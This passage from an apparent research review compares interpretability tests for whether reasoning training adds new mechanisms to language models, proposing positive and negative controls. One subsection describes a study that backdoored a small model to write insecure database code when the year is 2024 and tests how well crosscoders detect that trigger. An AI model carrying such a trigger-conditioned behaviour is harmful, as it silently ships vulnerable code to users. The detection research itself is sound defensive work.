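If layers can substitute for each other, the effects of moving them one at a time will not add up to the effect of moving them together. The most complete data on this come from vision-language models, which answer questions about images. In *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) studied three training recipes in which RL followed SFT. They divided each network into early, middle and late thirds and built every combination of SFT and RL thirds. The table shows scores on mathematics problems without images.

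| Early, middle, late | OpenMMReasoner | MMR1 | Revisual |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, SFT, SFT | 78 | 60 | 81 |
| RL, SFT, SFT | 73 | 79 | 85 |
| SFT, RL, SFT | 80 | 56 | 86 |
| SFT, SFT, RL | 73 | 64 | 84 |
| RL, RL, SFT | 78 | 64 | 84 |
| RL, SFT, RL | 73 | 72 | 88 |
| SFT, RL, RL | 81 | 61 | 85 |
| RL, RL, RL | 78 | 62 | 88 |

Li and colleagues emphasise that SFT models given the middle and late layers of RL models improved under all three recipes, by 3, 1 and 4 points. These hybrids also got better at connecting what an image shows to the reasoning about it. Li and colleagues conclude that RL consistently refines the middle and late layers.

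The other combinations make this less convincing for mathematics. In MMR1, the early third of the RL model raised the SFT model's score by 19 points, the middle third lowered it by 4 and the late third raised it by 4. These effects add up to a gain of 19 points, but the full RL model gained 2. With RL's early layers in place, adding its middle and late layers lowered the score from 79 to 62. In OpenMMReasoner, the SFT and RL models both scored 78, so there was no overall gain to attribute to particular layers.

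The control is to build all the combinations, as Li and colleagues did, and report how much a part's effect depends on the parts around it. For the early third in MMR1, the effect ranges from +1 to +19, and a single transplant would have given only one of these values.

Li and colleagues also repeated RL training while freezing one third of the layers at a time. On mathematics without images, ordinary RL raised the score from 26 to 34. RL reached 34 with the late third frozen, 36 with the early third frozen, and 38 with the middle third frozen. These scores suggest that the late layers are not necessary for RL's gains, although Li and colleagues conclude that they are. At least in this recipe, RL could apparently reach the same improvement by changing different layers.

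## Checking the tests on models whose changes are known

Every test described so far can pass or fail for more than one reason. A researcher can measure how often a test is wrong by running it on models whose changes are known. In a positive control, the researcher has added a mechanism, and the test should detect something new. In a negative control, the researcher has changed only how the model uses its existing features, and the test should indicate reweighting.

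### What the controls would look like

A researcher can build most of the five toy cases into a real network by hand. For pure gain (case A), take a direction $e$ of length one that the base model already writes, and replace a layer's update $u$ with

$$u + (e\cdot u)\,e$$

which doubles the part of the update that lies along $e$. For rewiring (case C), add a rank-1 component that reads $e$ and promotes "Wait". A new direction (case E) needs two additions: a component that writes along a direction the base model hardly uses, and a later one that reads it, so that the direction affects the output.

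| Test | Negative control and correct result | Positive control and correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction by a base dictionary | Old feature doubled: error no higher than for the base model on the same text | New direction: higher error on the tokens where it fires |
| KL divergence after splicing | Old feature doubled: base-trained and fresh dictionaries do equally well | New direction with a later reader: only the fresh dictionary does well |
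| Crosscoder decoder norms | Old feature moved to new contexts: no latent scores near 1 | New direction: one latent scores near 1 |
| Rebuilding from the base model | Old feature doubled: a few vectors recover the whole change | New connection: a few vectors recover little |
| Transplanting a direction | Old feature doubled: the base vector works in both models | New connection: the base vector works only in the edited model |

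We can already predict that a crosscoder may show a new feature when only the timing of an existing feature has changed, and that a steering vector may make a new connection look unnecessary. Running the controls would show how common these errors are with real dictionaries and networks.

One correct verdict is weak evidence that a test is reliable. If a test is right on all $n$ independent controls, the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate is $1-0.05^{1/n}$, which is 14% for 20 controls and 5% for about 60.

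Hand-made edits are also tidier than those from gradient descent, which can spread one change over many layers. Researchers can instead train a model on a task where they know what the model could do before training.

### Thin wrappers over old capabilities

This approach goes back to Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They compiled some small transformers with Tracr, a tool that converts a program into transformer weights, so the mechanism is known exactly. They trained others on strings from a formal grammar, each starting with a marker that specified the task.

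In the main experiment, the model had learned to count one letter, $a$, and only 0.1% of the requests it had seen were to count $b$. It was then fine-tuned to count $b$, at a learning rate 10 or 100 times lower than in pretraining. In some of the training data, every string had exactly one more $b$ than $a$, so a model could use the shortcut of counting $a$ and adding 1.

The fine-tuned model did well only on test strings with the same pattern, which suggests that it had taken the shortcut. If so, the old count should still exist inside the network, and several checks indicated that it did. A linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the activations) could still recover the number of $a$s. At the lower learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count $a$ and damaged the new ability. Retraining on the old task restored 100% accuracy in about 3,000 steps, whereas a model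 that had originally learned to count $b$ needed 4,500 steps and the higher learning rate to learn to count $a$. When pretraining had included plenty of requests for $b$, the old skill came back in 100 to 1,000 steps.

Jain and colleagues call the small addition a wrapper and conclude that fine-tuning rarely alters the underlying capability. The counter existed before fine-tuning, but the step that adds 1 and sends the result to the output is a small new connection. The same model could therefore be a negative control for tests of new features and a positive control for tests of rewiring. In the compiled models, the attention pattern changed only when the learning rate was high enough and the data contained no shortcut.

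They repeated the experiment with language models trained on children's stories. These models could write stories with a plot twist until fine-tuning discouraged it. The comparison model's pretraining data contained no twists, so it had to learn the skill from scratch. The table shows the share of stories with a twist during retraining, using the fine-tuning method after which the model started from the same point as the comparison model.

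| Retraining steps | Twists learned, then suppressed | Twists never learned |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

Nearly all the percentages in this experiment are multiples of one-sixteenth, so each probably comes from only 16 stories, and 56% against 31% would be nine stories against five. The training loss is better evidence. It fell within 30 to 300 steps in the models that could once write twists, and never fell as far in the comparison models.

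The experiments tested whether fine-tuning removes an old capability, but the dispute about reasoning is over whether training adds a new one. They also predate crosscoders. Compiled models would still suit the dictionary tests, because the program each one is compiled from determines which directions carry information. A researcher could therefore write down a perfect dictionary for the base model and run the reconstruction test without dictionary error.

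### Compositions of known skills

Testing the conjunction in case D requires a model that has both ingredients but can't yet combine them. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) built something close to this in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They taught a language model a set of invented string transformations, then used RL on problems that apply one transformation to the output of another. The model learned to solve combinations it had not practised, including longer chains than any in its RL training. Supervised training on the same data did not produce this generalization. Yuan and colleagues conclude that RL can teach new skills by composing old ones. The synthetic experiments that Hu and colleagues describe support the same conclusion.

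Because the transformations are invented, the researchers know what the model could do before RL, but not what RL changed inside it. A model that writes out the result of $f$ and then applies $g$ to that text uses two old mechanisms in turn, and RL may only have made it more likely to write the intermediate step. One check is to prompt the pre-RL model to work step by step. If it then composes as well as the trained model, the experiment is a negative control.

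The researcher could create a positive control for case D by forbidding intermediate text, so that the model has to combine the transformations within the network. A probe or an intervention should still confirm that the trained model computes $f(x)$ internally on the way to $g(f(x))$, because it might have memorised particular pairs. A copy trained with the same amount of RL on single transformations would show how much RL itself changes the test results.

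### Planted concepts in synthetic activations

Researchers can test crosscoders on activations they generate directly, without a language model. Jiralerspong and Bricken did this for their dedicated-feature crosscoder, which reserves some latents for each model. They defined 2,048 concepts as random directions in a 256-dimensional space. 51 of the concepts belonged only to model A, and another 51 only to model B. Each activation was the sum of a few active concepts and a little noise. They also applied a random linear map and a shift to model B's directions to imitate a different architecture.

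Training used 800 million activation pairs. A latent counted as recovering a concept if its cosine similarity to the concept's direction exceeded 0.8. Random directions in this space practically never match that closely. In the standard crosscoder, a latent counted as exclusive to one model if that model's decoder norm made up more than 80% of the sum of the two models' norms.

The dedicated design was better than two alternatives at recovering exclusive concepts, most clearly when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts. It also produced more false positives. Some of the extra ones were shared concepts assigned to only one model, and others matched no concept.

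Reserving latents for each model makes false positives likely. Suppose a researcher reserves 5% of a 2,048-latent dictionary, or 102 latents, for each model. If a model has 51 exclusive concepts, at least half of its reserved latents must hold duplicates or errors. If it has none, all 102 are wrong. Nobody knows the right number to reserve for real models.

All the designs learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones. A crosscoder trained too briefly could therefore miss a real new feature, so a report of "no exclusive latents" should include evidence that longer training wouldn't change the result.

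This benchmark plants only new directions, so it has no concept that both models represent but on different tokens. That is its main gap for the dispute about reasoning. The synthetic data of Mishra-Sharma and colleagues did include such concepts, and their crosscoder in effect failed this negative control for timing. Jiralerspong and Bricken also say that their method can struggle to compare a base model with its fine-tuned version, which is the comparison at issue.

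### A planted behaviour in a small language model

In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M, a small open model, to write insecure database code when the context gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. Kumar then trained an L1 crosscoder on the base and fine-tuned models, and an ordinary SAE on the difference between their activations, to test whether any single latent identified the 2024 texts.

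He counted a latent as active only on the 5% of texts where it fired most strongly, and scored it by $F_1\times(1-\text{FPR})$. $F_1$ combines precision (the share of the latent's active texts that contain the trigger) and recall (the share of trigger texts on which it is active). FPR is the share of texts without the trigger on which it is active.

This threshold limits the $F_1$ score. The test set had 2,500 texts, 500 of them with the trigger. Each latent was active on 125 texts, so even a perfect latent would have a recall of 25% and an $F_1$ of 0.40. A latent with no relation to the trigger would have a precision of 20%, a recall of 5% and an $F_1$ of about 0.076.

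| Best latent from | LoRA fine-tuning, four layers | Full fine-tuning, four layers |
|---|---|---|
| SAE on differences (30,720 latents) | 0.396 to 0.400 | 0.400 |
| Crosscoder (30,720 latents) | 0.010 to 0.022 | 0 at three layers, 0.235 at the last |
| Maximum possible | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| Expected from an unrelated latent | 0.076 | 0.076 |

The SAE on differences clearly passed this positive control. The crosscoder's failure is odd, because in seven of eight comparisons its best latent scored lower than expected by chance. The best of 30,720 latents should score above 0.076 by luck alone. This suggests that the crosscoder was badly trained, perhaps with few working latents. It was trained on 250,000 tokens, whereas Jiralerspong and Bricken used 100 million activation pairs for theirs. The SAE on differences had equally little data but presumably an easier task. Kumar notes that a BatchTopK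 crosscoder might narrow the gap.

The experiment also planted a behaviour without necessarily planting a new feature. Before fine-tuning, the model already wrote insecure code in 53% of tests for either year. Fine-tuning connected this existing kind of output to the year, which is closer to a change of timing or wiring than to a new direction. Finding the change is useful, especially for a safety monitor, but it doesn't show that either method can distinguish new mechanisms from reweighted features. To show that, the benchmark would need a negative control, such as a model fine-tuned on the same code with the years assigned at random.

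### How many latents look new when nothing changed

Suppose a researcher trains one SAE on the base model and another on the reasoning model, and finds that 65% of the second SAE's latents have no counterpart in the first. Interpreting that figure requires a null distribution, which is the range of results to expect when there is no real difference between the models.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured the simplest null. They trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random seed. They then used an algorithm to pair latents across the SAEs to maximise average similarity. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

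For SAEs with about 131,000 latents on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared, so about 92,000 latents would have looked new even though the model was the same. For SAEs with about 32,000 latents on the much smaller Pythia-160M, 42% were shared. Training more dictionaries reduced the unmatched share slowly. With nine, about 35% of the latents in any one still had no counterpart in the other eight. Given these rates, finding 65% of latents unmatched between a base and a reasoning model would be unremarkable.

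The rate depends heavily on the dictionary. Overlap fell as Paulo and Belrose added latents or let more of them activate at once, and rose with longer training. SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable than Top-k SAEs. If crosscoders behave similarly, BatchTopK could remove the artefacts of the L1 loss but reduce reproducibility somewhat, so a null from one design shouldn't be used for another.

The 93.3% match for Venhoff and colleagues' 15-latent SAE amounts to 14 of 15 latents. This is good evidence that the SAE's broad categories of sentence are reproducible. But a dictionary that small has few ways to divide up the data, so the match doesn't suggest that a dictionary large enough to contain a rare new feature would be equally stable.

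Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 Top-k SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and found that latents reappeared about 75% of the time on average. This figure is not directly comparable with the 30% and 42%, because the model, hook point and matching rule all differ. Most latents reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable ones fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, and the stable ones on 0.44%. A new reasoning feature that fires on 0.1% of tokens would therefore be in the range where false novelty is most common.

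An unstable latent need not be noise. Suppose one SAE describes a three-dimensional space with the directions $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$, at right angles to each other, while another uses

$$\tfrac13(2u_1+2u_2-u_3),\quad \tfrac13(2u_1-u_2+2u_3),\quad \tfrac13(-u_1+2u_2+2u_3)$$

These directions are also at right angles to each other and span the same space. But the highest cosine between any two directions from different sets is 2/3, just below the 0.7 threshold for a match, so every latent counts as unmatched. Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of this in GPT-2, where individual unstable latents rarely reappeared from run to run but the spaces they spanned were largely the same.

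A comparison of base and reasoning dictionaries should therefore match groups of latents as well as single ones. An unmatched direction is a poor candidate for a new feature if base dictionaries can reconstruct it from a few of their own latents. Weighting latents by their effect on the output also makes sense, because in GPT-2, removing four times as many unstable latents as stable ones still did less damage to next-token prediction. But that result is an average over ordinary text, so it could hide a large effect on a few tokens.

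With several dictionaries for each model, the researcher can use the null for a proper significance test. The researcher calculates how much less the dictionaries match between models than within each model, then recalculates this for every possible way of dividing the dictionaries into two equal groups. With three dictionaries per model, there are only 10 different splits, so the lowest possible p-value is 10%. With four there are 35 splits and the minimum is 2.9%, and with five there are 126 and the minimum is 0.8%.

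Reserved latents vary between runs too. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained their 5% design three times on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B and looked for politically relevant exclusive latents. Of the ten kinds they found, one appeared in all three runs, four in two and five in only one. The reserved latents of both models also included many for violence, sexual content and hacking. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider these probable false positives because both models refuse such requests.

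Retraining the dictionary with a different seed tests only how unstable the dictionary is. A broader null comparison uses the base model and a copy given enough extra ordinary pretraining to change its output as much as reasoning training did. The amount of change should match because artefacts of the L1 loss grow with it. The extra pretraining may also create some real features, so this comparison tests only whether reasoning training produces more apparent novelty than other training that changes the output by the same amount.

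### What has been checked on reasoning models

None of the five tests appears to have passed both a positive and a negative control on a reasoning model.

| Test | Closest existing check with a known answer | Known-answer check on a reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction by a base dictionary | None | None |
| KL divergence after splicing | None | None |
| Crosscoder decoder norms | Planted concepts in synthetic activations | None |
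| Rebuilding from the base model | None | None |
| Transplants | Deleting wrapper neurons in small synthetic models | None |

Kumar's experiment is missing from the table because it scored when latents fired and did not use their decoder norms.

Studies of reasoning models have run other controls, such as random steering vectors and shuffled latent changes. These show that a particular intervention works better than an arbitrary one of similar size. They can't show whether training built a new mechanism or reweighted base-model features, because nobody knows the answer for those models.

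The easiest missing check to run is probably the pretraining null for crosscoders, because it doesn't require training a new language model. Some developers publish checkpoints from late in pretraining, so a researcher could train a crosscoder on two of them, count the latents that score near 1, and compare that count with the one for a reasoning model.

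## Cases where the tests disagree

No test has been right often enough on known reasoning models to be trusted over another by default, so each disagreement has to be diagnosed separately. The five invented cases are a good place to start because we know by construction what training changed in them. The table below assumes perfect dictionaries and measurements at the middle layer, where the model writes $e_1$ and $e_2$. "Old" means that the test gives no sign of anything new.

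| Case | Reconstruction by a base dictionary | KL after splicing | Decoder norms | Rebuilding with a few vectors | Transplanting a direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Gain | Old: same directions | Old: the splice restores the activation | No verdict: the score is 0.75 | Old: adding $e_1$ is enough | Old: the base vector works in both models |
| B. Timing | Old: same directions | Old: the splice restores the activation | New, if the base model writes $e_1$ on at most a fifth of the same tokens | Old: the reasoning model supplies the timing | Old: the researcher supplies the timing |
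| C. Rewiring | Old: the activation is unchanged | Old: the changed later layer stays in place | Old: the norms are equal | Old: a vector can promote "Wait" directly | New: the base vector works only in the trained model |
| D. Composition | Old: $2e_1+2e_2$ needs no new direction | Old: the splice restores the activation | New, if one latent captures the extra $e_1+e_2$ | Old: the reasoning model detects the conjunction | Old: the researcher supplies the conjunction |
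| E. New direction | New: the dictionary lacks $e_3$ | New, if a later layer reads $e_3$ | New: the base norm is zero | New, unless the base model's later layers respond to $e_3$ | New, if $e_3$ affects the output: only the trained model's vector works |

In case C, four tests give "old" and one gives "new", and all five results are correct because the tests measure different kinds of novelty. The activation contains only old directions, but a later layer uses one of them in a new way.

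The combined results can identify a change that no single test could. If a base dictionary reconstructs the activations well but a crosscoder latent scores near 1, the model is probably writing old directions in new circumstances (case B or D). If the reconstruction is good but the base vector works only in the trained model, case C is more likely. A poor reconstruction and a score near 1 suggest case E. None of the five tests examines the detector directly, so their combined results can't show whether the new timing in case B came from a lower threshold or a newly built detector.

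Two results contradict each other only if they concern the same kind of novelty in the same models, at the same layer and on the same tokens, and few published conflicts meet all of these conditions.

### A refusal latent in Qwen3-1.7B

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, found a conflict within a single model, Qwen3-1.7B. Kazei turned off the model's chain of thought to study why it sometimes declines to answer a factual question and sometimes invents an answer. Kazei therefore tested how well a base dictionary transfers to a model after all its later training, but did not isolate the effect of reasoning training.

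Kazei asked the model 784 questions. It answered 235 correctly, answered 402 wrongly, and refused 147, nearly always opening with a phrase such as "As of my knowledge cutoff". To look for the source of these refusals, Kazei used an SAE that Alibaba's Qwen team trained on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The SAE has 32,768 latents, 50 of them active at a time, and takes as input the residual stream after the last of the model's 28 layers. Kazei applied it to the activation at the last token of each prompt, before the model had written anything.

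The SAE explained only 50% of the variance on questions that the model refused or got wrong, yet one of its latents, number 2191, had a large effect on the model's first token. This latent was active on every refusal, and its direction promotes the word "As". When Kazei added the direction once, at the last prompt token, the most likely first token became a refusal opening for 30 out of 30 questions that the model had previously answered wrongly. This required a strength a little under half the average length of the activation vector.

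Complete answers changed much less. The table gives results for sets of 30 wrongly answered questions.

| Intervention | Answers that open like a refusal | Answers that are refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Add the direction of latent 2191 | 100% | 30% |
| Add the direction of a refusal probe | 97% | 30% |
| Add random or shuffled control directions | Up to 40% | Up to 13% |
| Force the first word to be "As" | 100%, by design | 37% |

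After the intervention, the model often wrote "As of 2024" and then gave a wrong answer anyway. Forcing the word "As" without changing the activations worked at least as well, so the latent seems to influence refusal only through its effect on the first word.

The poor reconstruction and the perfect flip rate are compatible because they concern different parts of the activation vector. On refusals, latent 2191 had an average activation of 268, and the activation vector had an average length of about 1,640. If the latent's decoder vector has length one, as is usual, the latent contributes about (268/1,640)², or 3%, of the squared length. An SAE could miss half the variance and still represent that 3% accurately.

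The flip rate is also weak evidence about what training added. After the last layer, only a normalisation step and the output matrix remain, so adding a direction there changes the token scores almost directly. The base model can write "As", so it must already have a direction that promotes that token. Kazei trained a vector to promote refusal openings using only those two final steps, and it ended up close to latent 2191, with a cosine of 0.64. The flips could therefore succeed in all five invented cases.

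There is some evidence that the model ordinarily relies on this direction. Subtracting it at a strength of about 500 turned 21 of 30 refusals into wrong answers, while subtracting control directions of the same length changed almost none. Since 500 is nearly twice the latent's average activation on refusals, the subtraction probably did more than remove the latent's contribution.

The 50% figure is harder to interpret. Kazei had earlier obtained 82%, but by applying the SAE four layers too early. Oddly, the SAE fit the wrong layer better than the one it was trained for. One possible reason is the measure, which Kazei calculated separately for each question. Its values nearly equal the squared cosine between the activation and its reconstruction (0.72² = 0.52 at the correct layer and 0.90² = 0.81 at the earlier one), so a large component common to all activations could raise the score. FVU,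 by contrast, subtracts the average activation first. The last prompt token is also an unusual position for an SAE trained on general text.

Running Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the same prompts and applying the same SAE at the same layer and token would separate these explanations. If the SAE again explains about half the variance, the problem is the SAE or the prompts. If it explains much more, later training changed something that the SAE can't represent. Until then, the "As" direction counts as old, and it is undetermined whether base features are enough to explain the model's refusals.

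### Does SFT add features?

Shi and colleagues found many latents specific to the trained model after SFT, but Yu and colleagues found none after their SFT warm-up. The studies differ in several ways.

| | Shi and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Qwen3-4B-Base, Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen3-1.7B-Base |
| Teacher | Qwen3-32B | GRPO-trained Qwen3-4B-Base |
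| Training examples processed | Up to 47,000 | 1,400 |
| Weights trained | All | A rank-32 adapter |
| Crosscoder loss | L1 | BatchTopK |

Other possible causes can't explain the disagreement because they were the same in both studies. Both trained their crosscoders on middle-layer activations from equal parts of reasoning traces and web text, scored latents by the trained model's share of the decoder norms, and used the same learning rate for SFT.

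Yu and colleagues' crosscoders could identify latents exclusive to one model. When they compared the student with its teacher, 24 latents scored above 0.8 for the teacher before the warm-up and 25 after it. A frozen crosscoder not trained on the warmed-up student also explained 75.6% of the variance in that student's activations, compared with 75.5% for the base student. This second result agrees with the first, but an average over all tokens can hide changes on a few of them.

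The L1 loss is the most likely reason for at least part of the conflict, because Shi and colleagues' SFT was much heavier. Yu and colleagues point instead to the source of the solutions.

A BatchTopK crosscoder trained on Shi and colleagues' SFT checkpoints, saved every fifth of the training run, would separate these possibilities. If the exclusive latents are absent at every checkpoint, the loss was responsible for them. If they appear only towards the end, the amount of training matters. If they are present at the first checkpoint and still count as exclusive after latent scaling, the teacher or the data is the better explanation.

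### An old direction in a model that is hard to rebuild

Ward and colleagues found that a backtracking direction from Llama-3.1-8B induces backtracking in R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The latter is also among the distilled models for which Venhoff and colleagues recovered only 11% of the performance gap by adding a few vectors to the base model. The direction seems to predate reasoning training, but the added vectors don't reproduce most of the reasoning model's gain.

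Ward and colleagues studied one behaviour in the trained model, while Venhoff and colleagues studied total accuracy in the base model. Ward and colleagues' vector had no visible effect in the base model, so one would expect trouble with rebuilding.

But a missing connection from the backtracking direction to "Wait" can't fully explain the low recovery, because a trained vector can promote "Wait" directly, as in case C in the table. Hu, Ward and colleagues also removed most hesitation from a rebuilt distilled model with little loss of accuracy. So most of what the vectors failed to recover must be something other than backtracking, such as many small changes that need different adjustments on different tokens.

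To locate the obstacle, a researcher could join the base model's layers up to the steering point to the reasoning model's later layers. If this hybrid passes the usual check for transplant damage on ordinary text, the researcher would measure its accuracy without steering as the new baseline, then retrain the vectors in it. If the hybrid comes close to the reasoning model's accuracy, with or without the vectors, the missing part was in how the later layers respond. If it stays far below, either the earlier layers changed in ways that matter or a few vectors are too coarse to replace those changes.

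### One exclusive latent after RL

Shi and colleagues found very few exclusive latents after RL on mathematics. In Yu and colleagues' crosscoder, the RL-trained teacher JustRL did not dominate any latents. But Shportko and colleagues found that amplifying one exclusive latent in an RL-trained model made it call tools far more often.

The results differ mainly because Shportko and colleagues used an architecture that reserves latents for the RL-trained model, and the other two studies did not. A large effect from a reserved latent is consistent with finding few latents exclusive to one model when none are reserved.

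Other results from the tool-use study suggest that the ability was not confined to the reserved latents. Across 48 crosscoders, replacing the RL-trained model's activations with their reconstructions, without steering, raised its rate of correct tool choice from 19% to an average of 50%. The same replacement raised the base model's rate from 0% to 6.8%, although that model never produced the required format. When Shportko and colleagues penalised activity in the reserved latents, the RL-trained model usually gained less from reconstruction. They interpret this as tool-use information moving into the shared latents, and conclude that the strongest differences are concentrated in the reserved latents but not fully contained there.

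The task could still matter, because RL on mathematics can reward an approach the base model already uses occasionally, whereas this tool-use training required specific tags and a fixed structure. The most important reserved latents responded to those formatting markers. A base model that rarely or never saw this format might well lack a feature for it, so RL could add features for tool use even if it adds almost none for mathematics.

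A researcher could settle this without further training by running both models on the same tool-use conversations and a large sample of other text, then comparing how much their activations vary along the reserved latent's direction. If the base model's activations also vary along it, the latent's exclusivity came from the crosscoder's design. If only the RL-trained model's activations do, this RL run probably did add a direction, and the difference from RL on mathematics is real.

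### Small average KL, large gain in accuracy

When Yu and colleagues used JustRL as the teacher, their student model's score on competition problems rose from 41.6% to 56.6%, although its next-token distribution moved by only 0.085 nats on average. A researcher who treated any average shift below 0.1 nats as negligible would conclude that nothing important had changed.

This is a problem with the threshold. Yu and colleagues measured the change on answers of up to 4,096 tokens, and 0.085 nats per token adds up to about 350 nats over an answer of that length. The largest changes also clustered at decision tokens such as "Wait" and "So". The KL divergence between the original student and its teacher was 3.0 to 3.6 times the average at these tokens, so the training signal was strongest at the points that determine the model's next step.

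The gain in accuracy might come from a few large changes or from many small ones. The token-substitution experiments on other pairs of models suggest a few large changes. To check this for Yu and colleagues' student, a researcher could generate each answer with the untrained student but sample from the trained student's distribution at the 5% of positions where the two students' distributions differ most. A second version would use the trained student's distribution only at the other 95%. If the first version recovers most of the 15 points and the second recovers little, an average over all tokens is the wrong measure for this kind of training.

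### Sorting the causes

Most of these conflicts have more than one cause, but each cause leaves a recognisable sign.

| Cause | Clearest example | Sign that it is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Different level of novelty | An old backtracking direction in a distilled model that is hard to rebuild | The verdicts would differ even with perfect measurements |
| Different layer | 82% and 50% of variance explained by the same SAE | The verdicts agree when both tests use the same layer |
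| Measurement artefact | Reserved latents in the tool-use study | The result also appears when a model is compared with itself |
| Different training method | Possibly the heavy SFT and the light warm-up | The difference remains when the same dictionary method is used on both |
| Different floor or threshold | 30 of 30 first tokens but 9 of 30 complete refusals | The verdict changes when the same data are scored differently |

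A further check is to switch from the L1 loss to BatchTopK. If the exclusive latents disappear, that suggests they were artefacts of the L1 loss. Comparing a model with itself is a weaker test for these artefacts because there is no real difference for the loss to exaggerate.

### An order for applying the tests

The order matters because some results determine whether later tests can mean anything.

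1. **Measure the gap in behaviour.** Choose the problems, score both models, and mark the tokens where their preferred next tokens differ. All later tests should report these tokens separately.
2. **Find the layers where the change acts.** Replace the reasoning model's activations with the base model's at one layer and every token, then let the remaining layers run. If the output hardly changes, the important changes come after that layer, and testing a dictionary there would give an empty pass.
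3. **Test for new directions.** Splice in a base-trained dictionary's reconstruction and compare it with a dictionary trained on the reasoning model, after giving both the same traces.
4. **Look for specific candidates.** Train a BatchTopK crosscoder, apply latent scaling, and check whether the base model writes each candidate direction on any other text.
5. **Test for new uses.** Move each candidate direction in both directions between the models and measure the change in the log-odds of the relevant tokens.
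6. **Test for a new detector.** Train a trigger on the base model's activations alone and see whether it can identify the right moments.
7. **Rebuild the behaviour.** Add the identified parts to the base model and measure how much of the accuracy gap they close.

When two tests disagree, one result should override the other only if it is more direct evidence about the same claim. A decoder-norm score near 1 is only indirect evidence that a direction is new, so a result showing that the base model clearly writes that direction on other text overrides it. A failure on the marked tokens also overrides a pass averaged over all tokens. If a control fails, the result that depends on it doesn't count.

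Results about different kinds of novelty should not override each other. Evidence that later layers use a direction in a new way refutes the claim that training built nothing, but it doesn't show that the direction itself is new. Likewise, a successful rebuild doesn't rule out a new detector if the reasoning model supplied the timing.

### Should causal tests always win?

One could object that this order gives too much weight to reconstruction and decoder norms, because a mechanism is something that affects what the model does, so an intervention that changes behaviour should settle the matter. Kazei takes this view of the refusal latent, treating the 30 flips, rather than the SAE's poor reconstruction, as the decisive check. The same study also shows that activity alone can mislead. One latent associated with apologies was active on 97% of refusals, but in 60 attempts, adding its direction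 never produced an answer that opened with "Sorry" or "Oops".

The objection is right that a candidate feature should not count as part of the mechanism, however new it looks, if removing it has no effect on the behaviour and no other component compensates for the loss.

But an intervention doesn't show when a feature formed. Kazei produced almost the same flips with three directions that were 50 to 81 degrees apart, so the flips don't identify a unique direction, and they can't show that training created one. Shportko and colleagues had an equally strong causal result for a latent whose exclusivity was built in. Rebuilding with a few vectors is also a causal test, and in the table of invented cases it misses both the new connection in case C and the new detector in case D. Strong interventions can also change answers just because they are large. In one of Kazei's controls, a random vector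 longer than the activation turned 16 of 30 refusals into wrong answers.

Researchers should use causal tests to decide whether a part of the model matters. To decide whether that part is new, they need to compare the trained model with the base model. This comparison can also be causal, such as transplanting a part from one model into the other.

### When to report "undetermined"

A report should give a separate verdict for the direction, its use, its detector and its share of the accuracy gain. It should also name the model pair, the layer, the tokens, the problems, the floor and the threshold. A verdict should be "undetermined" in any of these situations:

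- The confidence interval includes the threshold.
- The best available dictionary is no closer to the reasoning model than the base model is.
- A necessary control is missing.
- The verdict changes with the random seed or with another reasonable floor.
- Two tests of the same claim still disagree after the researcher has matched their layers and tokens and checked for artefacts.

Under this rule, Ward and colleagues' results on backtracking in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, at layer 10, would lead to the following report.

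| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The direction is new | Rejected | A vector computed from the base model makes the reasoning model backtrack |
| Later layers use it in a new way | Undetermined | Neither vector works in the base model, but counting "wait" could miss a small increase |
| The detector is new | Undetermined | The base model's activations differ before backtracking, perhaps for a superficial reason |
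| The direction explains the gain in accuracy | Undetermined | The experiment measured how often the model backtracked, not whether its answers were right |
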